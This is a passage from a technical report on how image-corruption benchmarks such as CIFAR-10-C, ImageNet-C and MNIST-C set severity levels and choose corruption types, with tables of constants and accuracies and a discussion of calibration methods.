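| | ImageNet | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
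| Brightness: amount added | 32 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | 64 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| | ImageNet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| JPEG: quality (lower is stronger) | 32 | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |
| | 64 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| | ImageNet | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Pixelation: scale factor (lower is stronger) | 32 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| | 64 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
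| | ImageNet | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

### The same level on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet

Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation at ImageNet level 1 as at CIFAR level 3, and a higher one at ImageNet level 2 (0.12) than at CIFAR level 5 (0.10). The contrast setting is the same at ImageNet level 1 and CIFAR level 3, and the brightness setting is the same at ImageNet level 3 and CIFAR level 5. For JPEG compression and pixelation, the mildest ImageNet setting is stronger than the strongest CIFAR setting.

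ImageNet-C uses much harsher constants than CIFAR-10-C, but the same constant can do different amounts of damage to a large and a small image. At level 5, the two defocus blurs are about equal relative to the picture. ImageNet-C's radius of 10 pixels is 4.5% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph, and CIFAR-10-C's radius of 1.5 pixels is 4.7% of the width of a CIFAR image. Pixelation at ImageNet level 5 leaves a grid of 56 by 56 blocks, which is finer than a clean CIFAR-10 image. Noise behaves similarly. Shrinking a 224-pixel image to 32 pixels averages blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, which divides independent noise by seven. The level 5 ImageNet noise of 0.38 would shrink to about 0.054, between CIFAR levels 1 and 2, ignoring clipping (this report's calculations).

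A classifier can combine evidence from the many pixels that an object covers in a large photograph, even though it doesn't shrink the image first. A frog in a 32×32 image covers far fewer pixels, which is presumably why the CIFAR constants are milder.

The 64-pixel lists follow no single rule either. Their noise and JPEG constants mostly lie between those of the other two sets, while their contrast and brightness constants are the same as ImageNet's. Level 3 in CIFAR-10-C therefore has little in common with level 3 in ImageNet-C, and a model's accuracy at one can't be used to judge whether it did well or badly at the other.

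One way to keep a severity level consistent across image sizes is to define lengths relative to the image. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests person detection in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, specifies blur lengths and similar parameters per 1,000 pixels of the longer side and scales them when the code runs. This method doesn't work for noise, because the standard deviation of noise isn't a length.

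### Uneven steps

The steps between severity levels are uneven even within one list of constants. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise rises by 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on 32-pixel images, and by 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12 on ImageNet. A graph with levels 1 to 5 evenly spaced along the bottom hides this, so a sudden bend in the accuracy curve may come from the spacing of the constants.

Corruption types with several constants are harder to interpret, because the constants don't always rise and fall together. The table shows what defocus blur and elastic transformation do to a 32-pixel image at each level. All the values were calculated for this report from the constants in YAMLE.

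| Level | Defocus: weight a pixel keeps for its own value | Elastic: largest shift of the three fixed points | Elastic: typical local displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2.6 pixels | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 2.2 pixels | 0.04 pixels |
| 3 | 45% | 1.9 pixels | 0.22 pixels |
| 4 | 20% | 1.6 pixels | 0.41 pixels |
| 5 | 11% | 1.0 pixel | 0.54 pixels |

Defocus blur gets steadily stronger, but at levels 1 to 3 its disk covers only one pixel, so it is just a slight Gaussian blur of width 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. Gaussian blur, one of the four validation types, has a width of 0.4 at level 1 and 0.6 at level 2, which makes it almost identical to defocus blur at levels 1 and 3. On CIFAR-sized images, a researcher who tunes on Gaussian blur is therefore tuning on part of the test.

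In elastic transformation, the local warping grows with the level while the stretching of the whole image shrinks. Their typical combined displacement along each axis, measured at the three fixed points, falls from about 1.5 pixels at level 1 to 0.8 at level 5 (this report's calculation). Level 5 can still be the hardest, because fine local warping breaks up edges that a smooth stretch leaves intact, but it isn't a stronger version of the level 1 distortion. In the ImageNet version, the largest shift is 22 pixels at level 1, 45 at level 2, and 4.5 at levels 3 to 5.

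Snow at levels 4 and 5 starts with the same proportion of flakes, about 12% of the noise values. Level 5 enlarges them less but streaks them further and whitens the image more. In glass blur, the only setting that differs between levels 1 and 2 is the width of the Gaussian kernel, which is 0.05 pixels at level 1 and 0.25 at level 2. Both kernels are so narrow that a pixel keeps more than 99% of its own value, so the results differ only because of rounding and the random pixel moves (this report's calculation).

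### Parameter, visible damage and accuracy

"Severity" can mean the size of the parameter, the damage a person sees, or the accuracy a reference model loses. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2025) separates these. In its diagram of the common-corruptions method, the corruption type, the level and the clean image determine the corrupted image. Image quality and model performance are separate variables, and researchers have to study how they are related. The setup doesn't guarantee that quality and performance fall together, or that either falls by the same amount for two corruption types at the same level.

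On CIFAR-10-C they clearly don't. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) reports errors by corruption type for a ResNet-26, a 26-layer convolutional network. The table gives some of these errors in per cent. The last column is for a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial attacks.

| Test images | Baseline, level 1 | Baseline, level 2 | Adversarial logit pairing, level 2 |
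|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.9 | 8.9 | 16.5 |
| Brightness | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| Contrast | 9.0 | 10.0 | 29.2 |
| Defocus blur | 9.0 | 9.9 | 17.8 |
| Elastic transformation | 13.2 | 13.1 | 20.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 21.7 | 31.7 | 18.0 |
| Glass blur | 44.0 | 42.6 | 20.7 |

At level 1, the baseline network makes no more errors on brightened images than on clean ones, while its error rate on glass blur is almost five times as high. The size of the pixel changes doesn't explain such gaps. Brightness at level 1 raises a grey pixel by about 13 out of 255, and Gaussian noise at level 1 has a similar standard deviation of about 10 (this report's calculation), but only the noise increases the network's errors.

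Two corruption types get slightly easier from level 1 to level 2. The difference is 0.1 points for elastic transformation, or ten images out of 10,000, and 1.4 points for glass blur. If Hendrycks and Dietterich made the released files with the constants in YAMLE, the glass blur difference must come from the random moves or rounding, because the two levels are otherwise identical.

The last column shows that accuracy loss depends on the model as well as the images, so a ranking of corruptions by difficulty applies only to the model it was measured on. At level 2, glass blur is the hardest of these corruptions for the baseline network, and contrast is among the easiest. For the adversarially trained network, contrast is the hardest by a wide margin, and Gaussian noise adds only 1.5 points to its error on clean images.

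Visible damage doesn't match across types either. On ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise causes much more visual change at level 1 than defocus blur does, as the measurements in the next part show. The two types also differ at level 1 on the other two meanings of severity. Their constants are in different units, and their error rates on CIFAR-10-C are 21.7% for Gaussian noise and 9.0% for defocus blur.

Some researchers treat a severity level as if it were equally severe for every corruption type. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) combines all 15 types at each level of CIFAR-10-C into a single validation set per level. The combined sets are in the right order, since the baseline ResNet-26's average error over the 15 types rises from 15.5% at level 1 to 18.8% at level 2. But glass blur alone causes 36% of the errors that level 1 adds to the clean rate, while four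 types (defocus blur, fog, brightness and contrast) together add less than 1% (this report's calculations). A method that handled glass blur well would therefore seem to handle mild corruption well in general.

*SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering image representations, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the labelled object. Its results for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, also show that the same severity level can affect accuracy differently even for similar types of noise. CLIP's accuracy visibly drops from level 3 under Gaussian noise, but only from level 4 under shot noise. Yet at level 3, shot noise is stronger on a mid-grey pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.20 compared with 0.18 for Gaussian noise (this report's calculation).

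### Calibration against human vision

The most thorough attempt to replace the levels with a visual scale comes from Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They measure damage with Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the information that a person could extract from the original image remains in the corrupted one. For a clean image $x$ and a corrupted image $x'$, the visual change is

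$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \max\big(0,\; 1 - \text{VIF}(x, x')\big),$$

which runs from 0 (no loss) to 1 (nothing left). The maximum handles cases where the "corruption" improves the image, which gives a VIF above 1.

Instead of choosing five constants, they draw the parameter at random from a continuous range, corrupt 50,000 images per type, and sort the results by visual change into 40 bins. They then fit a smooth, never-rising curve $s(v)$ to the accuracy in the bins. The area under it,

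$$\hat{R} = \int_0^1 s(v)\,dv,$$

is the model's score. A level number appears nowhere in the calculation, and an image with a lot of frost simply goes into a higher bin than one with a little. This also handles a problem that no list of constants can solve. The same increase in brightness hides an object in an already bright photograph but can reveal one in a dark photograph, so images at a single level differ in how badly they suffer.

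Shen and colleagues then checked how much of the visual scale ImageNet-C covers, counting a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images.

| Corruption type | Share of the visual scale covered by ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% |
| Frost | 43.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% |
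| Glass blur | 33.3% |

The corruptions also cover different parts of the scale. Defocus blur has no images below 0.2 or above 0.8, whereas Gaussian noise has almost none below 0.5. All five levels of Gaussian noise, even level 1, therefore fall in the heavily damaged half of the scale. These figures apply only to ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C uses different constants and much smaller images, so it would need to be measured separately.

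The gaps can change which model ranks higher. Under Gaussian noise, one ResNet-50 trained on stylized photographs (SIN) beats a related model (SIN_IN_IN) on ImageNet-C but loses to it on the continuous measure. Shen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the missing lower half. That is plausible, but their own score also depends on a choice to weight every degree of visual change equally. Half of the score comes from images with less than half of the possible damage, which favours models that do well on nearly clean images. They acknowledge that other uses may need different weightings, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

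A crowdsourced experiment with 7,718 participants measured human performance on the same scale, using 14 corruption types, nine of them from ImageNet-C. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories. Participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on clean ones. As the corruption gets stronger, human accuracy falls slowly at first, then much faster after a turning point.

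Visual change doesn't fully measure how hard an image is for people, because the turning point varies by corruption type. The human curves for the four kinds of noise are statistically indistinguishable, and so are those for five kinds of blur, but the remaining types differ from both groups and from one another. Two noise images with the same $\Delta_v$ are therefore about equally hard for a person, but a noise image and a frost image with the same $\Delta_v$ may not be. Even types that are equally hard for people can differ for networks. Above a visual change of 0.8, the models did better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise.

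The short viewing time makes the comparison with networks fairer but the results less useful for judging whether a corruption preserves the label. An image that people can't name after 200 milliseconds may be easy to recognize after five seconds. VIF also works only for changes to pixel values, so the scale doesn't cover geometric distortions such as elastic transformation.

### Image-quality measures without a large human study

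It takes less work to set the levels with a standard image-quality measure and check the result on a few people. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for estimating motion and depth from images, does this with SSIM (structural similarity), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. It uses a target SSIM of 0.7 for every corruption except noise, which has a target of 0.2. Noise lowers SSIM drastically before it looks as bad as the other corruptions, so a target of 0.7 would have made it much too weak.

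The check was small, with 14 user studies of ten samples each. For each sample, the participant saw a clean image and three corrupted versions, with SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and picked the one that was clearly corrupted but still plausible. Participants agreed with the benchmark's choice in 87.14% of cases, or 122 out of 140 (this report's calculation), well above the one third expected from guessing. But with only three widely spaced options, the result supports a value of roughly 0.7 and doesn't show whether 0.7 is better than 0.6 or 0.8.

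The severity levels also depend on which measure is used to calibrate them. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS at levels 1 to 5 for a large collection of degradation functions. PSNR depends on the average squared pixel difference, and LPIPS compares features computed by a trained network. For one function, an incorrect black level, calibrating with each measure would give a different set of levels. From level 1 to level 4, LPIPS more than doubles, from 0.124 to 0.299, while the loss in SSIM only rises from 0.087 to 0.108. PSNR, where lower is worse, rises from 17.6 decibels at level 1 to 17.8 at level 2, which makes level 2 the milder of the two.

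*AegisBench* sets a weaker requirement. For each of its nine corruptions, it specifies one image statistic whose average over 20 fixed test images must move in a stated direction across three levels. Eight of the nine pass directly. The check doesn't make a level equally severe across corruption types, and individual images may still move in the wrong direction. *AegisBench* also doesn't claim that its levels correspond to real incidents. But the check would catch an ordering mistake with very little work. The 32-pixel elastic transformation would fail it if the chosen statistic were how far the three fixed points move.

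### Calibration by a reference model's accuracy

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) needed corruptions of equal difficulty to study test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives. Researchers commonly tested such methods on one long sequence of the level 5 images from all 15 ImageNet-C corruption types. When accuracy rises in such a sequence, the network may have adapted well, or the next corruption may just be easier.

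Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), keeps difficulty nearly constant while the corruptions change. They constructed it as follows:

1. Interpolate the constants of each type to get levels from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which makes 21 levels.
2. Apply two corruption types to each image, one after the other, at every combination of levels.
3. Measure the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet validation images for each combination.
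4. Choose a target accuracy: 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard.
5. Move from one type to the next by lowering the first or raising the second by 0.25 at a time, along the path whose average accuracy is closest to the target.

The third step took more than 463 million corrupted images. The 15 corruption types form 210 ordered pairs, and each pair has 21 × 21 combinations of levels with 5,000 images per combination, for a total of 463,050,000 (this report's calculation). Calibrating single types at 21 levels would take only about 1.6 million images, so most of the computation comes from the pairs.

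The calibration met its targets, with the unadapted ResNet-50 scoring 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5%. CCC also produced failures that did not appear on the old sequence. ETA, one of the adaptation methods, reached 43.8% on the joined level 5 images, well above the unadapted network's 18.0%, but only 1.1% on CCC-Medium. We can't attribute that finding to equal difficulty alone, because CCC is also ten times longer and changes gradually. The runs did not become more consistent for every method, since the spread for SLR was 7.7 points on the old sequence and 18.4 on CCC-Easy, though the CCC runs also vary in speed.

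Images held at a constant difficulty for one network have a different difficulty for another. An unadapted vision transformer scores 42.0% on CCC-Medium and 22.0% on CCC-Hard. Press and colleagues report that its accuracy also stays steady along the sequence, which suggests that the calibration transfers between ordinary networks to some degree. The adversarially trained CIFAR network's unusual trouble with contrast suggests that the transfer has limits. An accuracy target also doesn't measure whether the corrupted images still match their labels. If a ResNet-50 gets 2% right, the images may be unreadable or the network may be weak. The transformer's 22.0% on CCC-Hard shows that many of those images still contained enough information to identify the object.

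*RDumb++* (2026) evaluates adaptation on CCC-Medium, in streams of one million images, with a ResNet-50, the same network used to set the benchmark's difficulty. This is convenient for studying adaptation, because every departure from the flat baseline comes from the adaptation method.

### Fixed levels or calibrated ones

Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted the score, rather than the images, to account for unequal difficulty. They divided a model's errors on each corruption type by AlexNet's, which stops a hard type from dominating the average just because every model does badly on it. This doesn't correct uneven steps between severity levels within a type. Press and colleagues also consider AlexNet an outdated baseline for current networks.

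The reasons for keeping the levels fixed are mostly practical. A list of constants is easy to apply, whereas a visual scale needs thousands of participants or a quality measure that people will argue about. Fixed files also let researchers compare scores from 2019 and 2026 on exactly the same pixels. If Hendrycks and Dietterich had calibrated their images to AlexNet in 2019, someone would probably have recalibrated them to a ResNet-50 by 2023 and to a transformer after that, and scores on each new version would not have been comparable with earlier ones.

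Equalizing accuracy can also hide real differences between corruptions. If glass blur hurts networks more than a change in brightness does, weakening glass blur until a ResNet-50 scores the same on both conceals that finding. Calibrating to human vision avoids this because network accuracy can still differ between corruptions.

Calibration is more justified when the conclusion depends on the severity level itself. Claiming that a model "tolerates moderate corruption", or that it handles blur better than noise at equal severity, requires a scale that defines "moderate" and "equal", which the level numbers don't provide. Ranking two models doesn't require such a scale, as long as both are tested on the same files and the claim is limited to those files. Even then, the order can depend on which part of the severity range the constants cover, as the SIN example shows. For MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer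 tuned a single severity for each corruption type instead of using levels, which makes the choice of that value matter more.

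## Choosing which corruptions to include

A benchmark can only reveal weaknesses to the corruption types it contains, so the choice of types matters as much as their severity. MNIST-C is a good case to study because Mu and Gilmer explain how they cut 31 candidates to 15 and report the accuracy of six networks on each.

### How Mu and Gilmer chose the 15 types

They took the candidates from earlier work on robustness and image processing and gave each an adjustable severity. Then they trained convolutional networks on various combinations of the 31 to find out which corruptions affected the networks in similar ways. Four criteria guided the final choice:

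- Non-triviality: the corruption should lower the accuracy of various models.
- Label preservation, which they call semantic invariance: a person should still read the same digit.
- Realism: a model could plausibly meet the corruption without anyone attacking it.
- Breadth: the set should cover many kinds of corruption and avoid types that look alike or cause the same failures.

The first two criteria also determined the severity. For each type, Mu and Gilmer looked for a value strong enough to expose blind spots in current networks but mild enough to leave the digit readable. They judged readability by looking at the images. Their appendix shows random samples of the ordinary network's mistakes, and they say a person could easily classify most of the images it got wrong. They report no test with participants, so their statement that a network remains far below human performance on MNIST-C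 relies on an assumed human figure, though the assumption is probably fair for digits.

Seven of the 15 corruption types in MNIST-C are modified versions of Hendrycks and Dietterich's functions. One of these, spatter, was only a validation type in ImageNet-C. Shear, scaling, rotation and translation are geometric changes that ImageNet-C lacks. Canny edges applies a standard edge detector, which leaves only the outline of the digit. Stripe inverts the pixels in a vertical band down the middle of the image, and zigzag and dotted line each draw a line across the digit at a random angle.

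The rejected candidates include defocus blur, snow, frost, contrast, JPEG compression, full inversion of the image, and "pessimal noise", a noise pattern that Mu and Gilmer optimized to raise the ordinary network's training loss. The paper doesn't give reasons for individual rejections, and its results tables cover only the 15 selected corruptions, so we can't check why Mu and Gilmer included a stripe of inverted pixels but not full inversion.

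Realism seems to have been the most flexible criterion. Mu and Gilmer attribute each corruption to the camera, the environment or a physical change to the digit. That works for translation, since people often write off-centre. But they count the inverted stripe as environmental and Canny edges as a physical modification. It's hard to imagine a scanner or a pen producing either, so breadth is a better justification for including them.

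### Results by type

Three of the six networks in the table, A, B and C, had adversarial training. A and B trained on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes an image in small steps to increase the network's error. C has the same architecture as B but trained against a second network that generates the attacks. The capsule network is an alternative to the usual convolutional network, and ABS classifies digits using generative models. Values are accuracies in per cent, rounded to one decimal place. The clean digits come first, followed by the corruption types from hardest to easiest for the ordinary network.

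| Corruption type | Ordinary | Adversarial A | Adversarial B | Adversarial C | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Translate | 56.3 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 63.7 | 50.2 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 62.8 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 62.5 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 65.2 | 50.1 | 62.3 | 16.3 | 52.1 |
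| Zigzag | 91.8 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Motion blur | 93.7 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 82.5 |
| Rotate | 93.7 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Glass blur | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 57.5 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 85.5 | 97.1 |
| Scale | 96.0 | 85.9 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 96.3 | 86.2 |
| Brightness | 97.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 98.1 |
| Shear | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
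| Spatter | 97.8 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 98.1 | 95.2 |
| Dotted line | 98.1 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 98.5 |
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.3 |

Translation and Canny edges account for 58% of the errors that the 15 corruptions add to the ordinary network's clean error rate (this report's calculation). Shot noise and shear barely meet the non-triviality criterion, since none of the six networks loses more than 1.7 points on either. Brightness is one of the most informative types in the set because accuracy drops sharply on it for four of the other five networks, even though it looks trivial for the ordinary network.

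Mu and Gilmer attribute the collapse of the adversarially trained networks to the thresholding described earlier. This is plausible for network A, where earlier researchers found the thresholding. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the capsule network had no adversarial training in this comparison and still falls to 19.67%.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) compares another adversarially robust digit network with an ordinary one of the same architecture. The robust network scored 11% under brightness, but the ordinary one scored only 34%, so the architecture was already weak there. The paper also reports a similar weakness on colour photographs, where pixels don't cluster at black and white. Adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's score from 45.8% to 5.8% on ImageNet-C's fog corruption and from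 39.1% to 7.8% on its contrast corruption. Adversarially trained networks seem to have a more general problem with washed-out images, and thresholding may be the form it takes on MNIST.

### The drawback of tuning severity on current networks

Tuning the severity until networks fail makes the average score partly a design decision. Mu and Gilmer could have lowered it by rotating the digits further. The ordinary network's 91% is therefore useful only for comparison with other networks on the same images.

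The tuning also ties the benchmark to particular networks, because current models differ too much for "strong enough to make current models fail" to be a well-defined severity. Fog lowers the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network by about 7.5 points. Rusak and colleagues report three other ordinary networks that score at least 98.8% on clean digits but 79%, 50% and 23% on MNIST-C's fog. Someone who tuned fog on the network that scores 23% would probably have settled on a much thinner fog, while someone who used the one that scores 79% might have left it nearly as it is.

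However, the tuning probably doesn't undermine the paper's main finding. Mu and Gilmer chose severities that expose weaknesses in ordinary convolutional networks, which should have favoured the other designs if it biased the comparison at all. The ordinary network still had the best average of the six.

### Corruption types that measure the same weakness

Mu and Gilmer describe the experiments behind their breadth criterion only in general terms. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) published the numbers behind a similar choice in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*. They started with 17 candidates from industrial applications and earlier research. They dropped JPEG compression and quantization (rounding pixel values to fewer levels) because these hardly reduced accuracy. They then checked the three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur for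 overlap by training a ResNet-18 on each kind and testing it on the others. Some of the blur results follow. Each value is accuracy on the corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss.

| Training images | Tested on defocus blur | Tested on zoom blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| With defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| With zoom blur | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Training on either blur removes most of the damage from the other. The noises overlap even more, and the final set of ten has only one noise and one blur.

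The same team later turned this comparison into a number, which Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, apply to 40 corruptions. Let $R_b^a$ be the score on corruption $b$ of a network trained on corruption $a$, and let $R_b^0$ be the score of a network trained only on clean images. The overlap between $a$ and $b$ is

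$$O_{a,b} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_b^a - R_b^0}{R_b^b - R_b^0} + \frac{R_a^b - R_a^0}{R_a^a - R_a^0}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested one. For defocus and zoom blur, the fractions are 0.14/0.18 and 0.28/0.37, so the overlap is 0.77 (this report's calculation from the values above).

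Seven of the 15 main corruption types in ImageNet-C are noise or blur, so together they make up 47% of an average over types. Laugros and colleagues (2019) criticize this emphasis and point out that ImageNet-C has no occlusion, translation or rotation. A method that helps with noise and blur can improve results on nearly half the benchmark, even though these results may reflect only two underlying abilities.

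How much the noises overlap depends on the images, so it would be a mistake to drop two of the three from every custom variant on this evidence. Mu and Gilmer kept both shot noise and impulse noise, and their results justify that choice. Fine-tuning the ordinary network on impulse noise raised its accuracy on that noise from 95.20% to 98.72%. Fine-tuning on the other 30 candidates, including shot noise and speckle noise, raised it only to 95.79%, about a sixth of that gain (this report's calculation). This is probably because shot noise and speckle noise leave black pixels unchanged, and most of an MNIST image is black, while impulse noise scatters white dots over the black background. On ordinary photographs, which have few perfectly black pixels, the noises are much more alike.

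### Overlap between training and test

Researchers can follow the rule against training on the test corruptions and still train on something very similar. Mu and Gilmer's hold-one-out experiment gives an idea of how much this matters. Fine-tuning on the 30 other candidates raised mean accuracy on the held-out type by only 1.3 points, while fine-tuning on all 31 brought the mean to 98.0%.

In the held-out tests, nine of the 15 selected types improved and six got worse. Zigzag rose from 91.79% to 96.13% with dotted lines and plain lines still in the training images. Fog rose from 91.68% to 96.57% with changes in brightness and contrast still in training. Stripe, which has no close relative among the candidates except perhaps full inversion, fell 16 points. A held-out score therefore depends on which similar corruptions remain in training. Leaving out fog does little to make the test new to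 a network that has trained on every other corruption that turns a black background grey.

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise as the only corruption, added to half of each batch. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, with almost no loss on clean images. Because Gaussian noise is itself one of the test corruptions, they also left out all three noise types and averaged accuracy over the other 12, which cover blur, weather and digital corruptions. On those, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, less than half the gain on the full benchmark.

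Removing the noise types also changes which method scores higher. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, scored 48.3% on all 15 types, slightly below Gaussian noise training. On the 12 types without noise, AugMix scored 50.4%, compared with 47.1% for Gaussian noise training.

The choice of noise level shows the overlap even more directly, because copying ImageNet-C's values mostly taught the network to handle ImageNet-C's own noise. The best single standard deviation for the training noise was 0.5, which is stronger than anything in ImageNet-C. When Rusak and colleagues instead drew the standard deviation from ImageNet-C's five values, accuracy was higher on all three noise types (for example, 67% against 58% on Gaussian noise) but lower on the other 12 corruptions (45.2% against 47.1%).

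Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets whenever the training included a test corruption, an easy convention that more papers could adopt. But the brackets don't flag training on corruptions that only resemble the test types. They trained one network on speckle noise, which the protocol allows because speckle is a validation type. It reached 46.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C with no Gaussian, shot or impulse noise in training, and about three quarters of its gain came from those three test types (this report's calculation from the rounded results). The overlap in AugMix is less obvious. AugMix leaves out operations that also appear in ImageNet-C, such as contrast and brightness, but keeps posterizing, which reduces the number of colour levels. Rusak and colleagues point out that a posterized image looks a lot like a heavily compressed JPEG, and JPEG compression is one of the test corruptions.

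On MNIST-C, Rusak and colleagues raised mean accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4% by training with Gaussian noise. This gain isn't directly comparable to the 1.3 points that Mu and Gilmer got from 30 corruptions, because the starting points differ. About half of Rusak and colleagues' gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%. Accuracy on translation barely changed, from 57% to 56%. On the same 15 types, Mu and Gilmer's held-out average was 92.15%, almost the same final accuracy (these are this report's calculations).

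### Measuring similarity, and a benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

"Similar" has so far meant that two corruptions look alike or respond to the same training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tried to measure it. They first trained a network with only the usual augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Its last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. They describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in those numbers:

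$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption $c$ is then the distance from the closest of many sampled augmentations $a$ to the corruption's average:

$$d = \min_a \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|.$$

The measure uses the closest sample instead of the average because networks learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

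Mintun et al. (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the augmentations to the corruption was above 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption generally gave lower error on it. Brightness was an exception, with little relation between distance and error. Some similarities between augmentations and corruptions are easy to miss. For example, averaging several sideways-shifted copies of an image produces something very like motion blur.

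If augmentations work mainly by resembling the test, they should do worse on a test that looks different. To check this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C's. The new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboard patterns that hide parts of the image, concentric waves, bright sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise. The team adjusted the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection procedure before seeing any other method's scores. The table gives error rates in per cent. The last two columns, in percentage points, are this report's calculation.

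| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

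AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so the new benchmark is unlikely to be simply harder.

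As with any short list, however, results on ImageNet-C-bar can depend on one or two corruptions. Without two of its ten, a blue noise pattern and the checkerboard, the errors would be nearly identical, at 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian. The distance measure can also be wrong. It places the blue noise far from impulse noise, although Mintun and colleagues note that the two are conceptually close. A second list of corruptions is therefore useful mainly for checking how much a result depends on the first list.

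They suggest treating corruption types like data points and using dissimilar types for validation and testing. Seen this way, a benchmark with 15 types is a very small test set. ImageNet-C's four validation types don't provide this separation because they closely resemble the test types. For example, Gaussian blur and defocus blur are almost the same at some levels at CIFAR size, as shown earlier.

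### Do these benchmarks predict failures on natural images?

Most people who run a corruption benchmark want to know how a model will cope with real images that differ from its training set, which researchers call natural distribution shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including 38 synthetic corruptions and several sets of unmodified photographs and video frames. Robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to the natural ones only weakly at best.

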